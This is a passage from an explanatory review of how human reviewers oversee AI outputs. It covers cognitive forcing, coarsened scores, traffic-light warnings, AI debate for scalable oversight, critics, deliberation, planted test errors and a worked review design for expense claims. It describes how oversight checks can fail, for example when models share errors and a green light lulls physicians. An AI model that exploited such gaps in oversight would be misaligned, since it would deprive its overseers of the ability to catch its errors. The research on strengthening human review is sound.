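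Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that interrupting people too much can overload them and lower their performance.

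The simplest form of cognitive forcing is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether three defendants were probably guilty. A supposed AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third. Half the participants gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's assessment, and half afterwards. Everyone also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment while it was on the screen.

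| Share of participants who were correct | Own verdict first | AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own verdict | 66% | 37% |
| AI wrong: verdict with the assessment on the screen | 43% | 34% |
| AI right: own verdicts on both defendants | 35% | 63% |

People who judged first did much better on the defendant the AI got wrong, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw its assessment. The remaining gap, 43% against 34%, could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment, but another 67 moved to "medium" probability of guilt, so the AI mostly made people unsure. An organisation that asks for a first answer and then lets the reviewer replace it may lose most of the benefit. Delaying the AI's answer also has a drawback, because people without it did worse when it was right (last row).

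People are more likely to keep a first answer when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for who was right. That fits the heart-sound experiment, in which physicians who answered first lost confidence in themselves and often gave up correct answers.

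#### Keeping the first answer

The organisation can avoid this problem by never asking the reviewer to reconsider. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When there are two possible answers and everyone's errors are unrelated,

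accuracy = a × [1 − (1 − h)²] + (1 − a) × h²

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is each person's. When the AI is right, the rule fails only if both people are wrong. When the AI is wrong, the rule succeeds only if both people are right.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting people see the AI's advice and decide. The rule did 10.4 points better when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues simulated the rule by pairing up people who had worked alone, so the results don't show how reviewers behave when they know a colleague may overrule them.

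The formula also shows when the rule does worse than the AI alone. Each person must be right more than 75% of the time for the rule to beat an AI that is right 90% of the time. With a 95% accurate AI, the threshold is 81%.

Another way to keep people's reasoning separate is to give them only part of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers showed no such imbalance.

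### Showing less of the AI's answer

Calibrated coarsening replaces a detailed AI score with a few broad categories. Suppose an AI estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 55%, so approving the loan is slightly better than refusing it. An overcautious loan officer who sees "55%" may refuse. If the system shows only "above 50%", the officer cannot tell this applicant apart from the others above 50%, whose average chance might be 75%, and is more likely to approve.

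In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) compared ways of showing an AI's score to loan specialists, 150 of whom took part. Specialists who learned only whether the score was above 50% made the right decision 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and were about 7% faster. They were right 6 points more often than those without AI. Cut-offs at 30% and 70% worked less well, so the benefit did not come from simplicity alone.

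The specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the best they could do was follow its score. Coarsening the score worked by making them follow it more closely, so it helps with under-reliance but does little for independence. It would make decisions harder for a reviewer who does have extra information, because "above 50%" doesn't show whether the AI was nearly certain or almost undecided, and the reviewer needs to know this to judge whether an override is sensible.

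### Warnings about particular answers

Reviewers who can't check everything closely should concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to direct them to those answers using nudges, which change how a choice appears but leave people free to make it. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

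The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may have offset around half of that drop, although the two trials used different physicians and different models.

The trial can't separate the effect of a reminder to be careful from the effect of extra information, because the warnings included the verdicts of three other AIs. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other language models may recognise such errors easily. If ChatGPT made a mistake that language models commonly share, all three could approve it, and a green light might make physicians less careful than they would be with no light.

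Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a red light appears on 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, with a green light on the rest. Of 1,000 answers, 160 get a red light, and 70 of those are wrong. A reviewer who reads only those 160 can find 70% of the errors by reading 16% of the answers. But the other 30 errors get a green light, so a reviewer who trusts it will miss them.

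### Arguments, critics and debate

Researchers studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, have proposed debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. The person has no single AI answer to anchor on and hears the case against each side.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right,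 and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group improved significantly, but it also started lower. Its final accuracy was 9 points above the comparison group's, a gap that chance could produce with only 80 to 90 people in each group. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, gives some support for debate, which raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3.

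People's confidence after reading a debate helped predict whether they were right. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of participants who read a debate on the statements they were judging answered correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28% were that confident, so an organisation using this cut-off would have to send the rest of its cases elsewhere. It could not simply use a cheaper AI as the judge, because debate did not reliably help the weaker models in the same study.

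Arguments for both sides helped less when people could also ask the AI for its own answer. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language with help from a model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each answer. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a clear improvement, and the model alone was 75% accurate. In an exploratory analysis, though, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. Everyone had a button for putting the question directly to the model, which may have anchored them to its answer, something the paired arguments were meant to prevent.

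An AI critic lists possible faults in another AI's output for the reviewer to check. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50 of 100 errors. A critic flags 60 of the errors, and the reviewer confirms 54 of those. If the reviewer also keeps searching and finds half of the 40 errors the critic missed, the total is 74. A reviewer who checks only the flags catches 54, four more than without the critic. The company that reviews AI-generated advertisements uses such a critic, but nobody has established how many of the extra faults its reviewers marked were real.

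#### Deliberating with a language model

A reviewer can also discuss a case with the AI point by point. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, had people predict whether applicants would get into graduate school. Participants first rated how much each part of an application, such as grades, helped or hurt. They then saw the AI's ratings and could argue about the differences. The AI revised its own rating according to

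new rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × person's rating] ÷ (1 − U + S)

where U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument as the system scored it. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the AI moves exactly halfway.

The experiment had 153 participants. Those who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who answered first and then saw the AI's prediction with an ordinary explanation. Over-reliance was 47% with deliberation and 65% without it, while under-reliance was similar, at 32% and 29%. However, Ma and colleagues had chosen cases on which the AI was right only half the time. If the same rates held for other AIs, deliberation would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 86% of cases, because people would reject slightly more good advice and there would be little bad advice to reject.

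Deliberation also makes the AI's final view depend on the reviewer's. Once a persuasive but mistaken reviewer has moved the AI's view halfway towards their own, the organisation can no longer count their agreement as two independent opinions. It should keep the ratings that both gave before deliberating.

### Effort and pay

Reviewers may object less often when objecting takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The people who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones.

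Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but people who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their criterion for objecting without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That would still be harmful where missed errors have serious consequences. An organisation could equalise the effort by having reviewers mark the relevant figure in the source table whether they accept or object.

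Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The bonus was only £0.75, but the chance of a £6 bonus did not help in the experiment on arguments for both sides either. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when a right one paid more. This may be because people can solve a maze by trying harder, whereas many of Beck and colleagues' participants did not know the reporting rules, and a bonus could not teach them the rules during the task. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules.

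Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than pay. Those who had expressed doubts about AI a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore help catch more errors, but people with different attitudes also differ in other ways, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey.

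### Separate verdicts, different AIs and assigned dissent

When several people review the same output, the organisation can collect their verdicts before they talk. Carro and colleagues used a majority vote to combine the separate verdicts people gave after a debate, and group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving confident people more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Other participants discussed the question in small groups for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were 63.0% accurate before talking and 62.2% afterwards. Discussion took time and did not improve accuracy, perhaps because participants had all read the same debate and could not settle the question by pointing to a document.

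Reviewers could also use different AIs. The evidence that this helps comes from panels of AI judges. When seven copies of one model discussed a case, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In panels that mixed several models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Outnumbered judges in the uniform panels gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, while those in the mixed panels gave up a wrong answer more often. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain all of the difference. People using different AI tools may also behave differently from AI judges. A second tool can also do harm if it is much less accurate than the first.

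Reviewers can look at different evidence instead. One might check an expense claim against the receipts while the other checks it against the card statement. Their mistakes should be less alike, but each may also lack the fact that would have made the fault obvious, as in the hidden-profile experiments. After recording their verdicts, they therefore need a way to pool what they found.

Assigned dissent means giving someone the job of arguing against the group's preferred answer, so that the group hears objections even if nobody believes them. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this by having participants discuss a question with two language models, each instructed to defend a different answer. One model therefore opposed whatever the participant believed. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. An assigned dissenter argues just as hard when the group is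 right, so colleagues who know this have reason to discount the objections.

### Planting known errors

An organisation needs known errors to tell whether any of these remedies works for its own reviewers. It can insert wrong outputs into the normal queue, count how many of them reviewers catch, and remove them before they take effect. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands did this once for each tester. Doing it regularly would show whether the catch rate is falling. It would also give reviewers more practice at objecting, although similar practice increased false alarms in the visual search experiments.

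The result depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. If it planted only misspellings and misplaced figures, Beck and colleagues' participants would appear to catch about 80% of errors. If half of the AI's real errors required knowledge of the rules, the true catch rate would be about 55%. Planting more of these easy errors would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate. Collections such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of annotated errors in reasoning, could supply harder ones. The AI's own past mistakes are probably better still, although an organisation has records only of those that somebody eventually noticed.

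### A design for 1,000 outputs a day

Suppose an AI recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 expense claims a day and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers check its work. Without seeing the AI's recommendations, each would catch 80% of its errors and disagree with 10% of its correct recommendations, and one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. The organisation could arrange the reviews in the following ways.

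| Who judges | Which claims | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 500 new claims each | The claim, the receipts and the expenses policy |
| The other reviewer | About 135 claims on which the first reviewer disagreed with the AI | The same documents, without either verdict |
| Both reviewers, separately | 20 past claims that the AI got wrong | The same documents, without either verdict |
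| Both reviewers, together at the end of the day | The past claims and any disputed new ones | The AI's reasons, both verdicts and, for past claims, the right answer |

All the claims arrive in one mixed queue, so reviewers can't tell a test from a new claim or know that a colleague has objected. Nobody can change a verdict after recording it, but the meeting gives reviewers the feedback they need to learn when the AI is reliable. Together the reviewers make about 1,175 judgments a day, which takes each person nearly five hours at 30 seconds per judgment. At two minutes per judgment, the organisation would need eight reviewers.

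To save time, the system could highlight the dates and amounts the AI relied on while hiding its recommendation. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought more analytically when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation. The highlighting could still draw reviewers' attention away from whatever the AI overlooked.

The organisation must also decide what an objection does.

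| Rule | AI errors stopped (of 50) | Correct recommendations blocked (of 950) | Judgments of new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer's objection is final | 40 | 95 | 1,000 |
| The second reviewer must also object | 32 | about 10 | 1,135 |
| Both review every claim and either can block it | 48 | about 181 | 2,000 |

Berger and colleagues' rule, which requires a second objection, lets 8 more errors through than relying on the first reviewer but blocks about 86 fewer correct recommendations. It is the better choice unless a missed error does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked recommendation. A missed error probably isn't that harmful for expense claims, but it might be for drug doses.

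#### How much the planted errors reveal

If the organisation plants 20 errors a day, one day's results give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 has a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. At the same catch rate, the interval narrows to 71% to 87% after five working days and 76% to 84% after 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the organisation needs about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it, or roughly three working weeks of each. It would notice a sudden collapse within days but could miss a slow decline for a month.

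Because both reviewers judge every planted error, the organisation also learns whether they miss the same ones. If their misses are unrelated, about 16 of the 400 errors will get past both reviewers. If 29 do, the correlation between their misses is about 0.2.

### What each view would choose

People who see review as an independent second check would adopt most of this design. Where errors are dangerous, they would let either reviewer block an output. They would also make second review automatic, because few people ask for a colleague's opinion when it is optional.

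Pessimists would doubt that anyone can read 500 claims a day with care, whatever order the screen shows things in. They would first measure how many of the planted errors reviewers catch. If the catch rate was poor, they would give the routine cases to automated checks, as Anthropic did with agent commands, so that people could spend longer on the rest. They would be wary of any remedy that makes more work for reviewers who object.

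Supporters of deference would object to hiding an AI's recommendations from reviewers when the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewers are less accurate. In Agudo and colleagues' study, participants did much worse on the cases the AI got right when they had to judge without it. Supporters of deference would prefer coarsened scores, case-by-case warnings and the rule that needs two objections. They might also worry that planted errors make the AI look worse than it is. With 20 planted errors added to the queue and discussed every evening, nearly 7% of the recommendations in the queue would be wrong instead of 5%.

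Researchers on team cognition would worry most that, in the mixed queue, a reviewer who knows something about a claim can't tell the colleague who is judging it. They would want reviewers to discuss disputed claims before the verdict, and they would plant errors at the start of the whole process to see whether wrong payments are stopped. People who want an independent check would reply that early discussion lets one reviewer's mistake spread to the other. Recording separate verdicts first, then discussing only the disputed claims before payment, would satisfy both sides but slow decisions.

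The disagreement over hiding the AI's recommendation is harder to settle by compromise, but the organisation could test it. During a trial, it would show the recommendation first on a random half of all claims and hide it on the rest. With 20 planted errors a day, each judged by both reviewers, it would collect enough judgments in about three working weeks to detect a 10-point difference in the catch rate. It would also add past claims that the AI got right to those it got wrong, to measure how many more good recommendations reviewers decide against when they can't see them.
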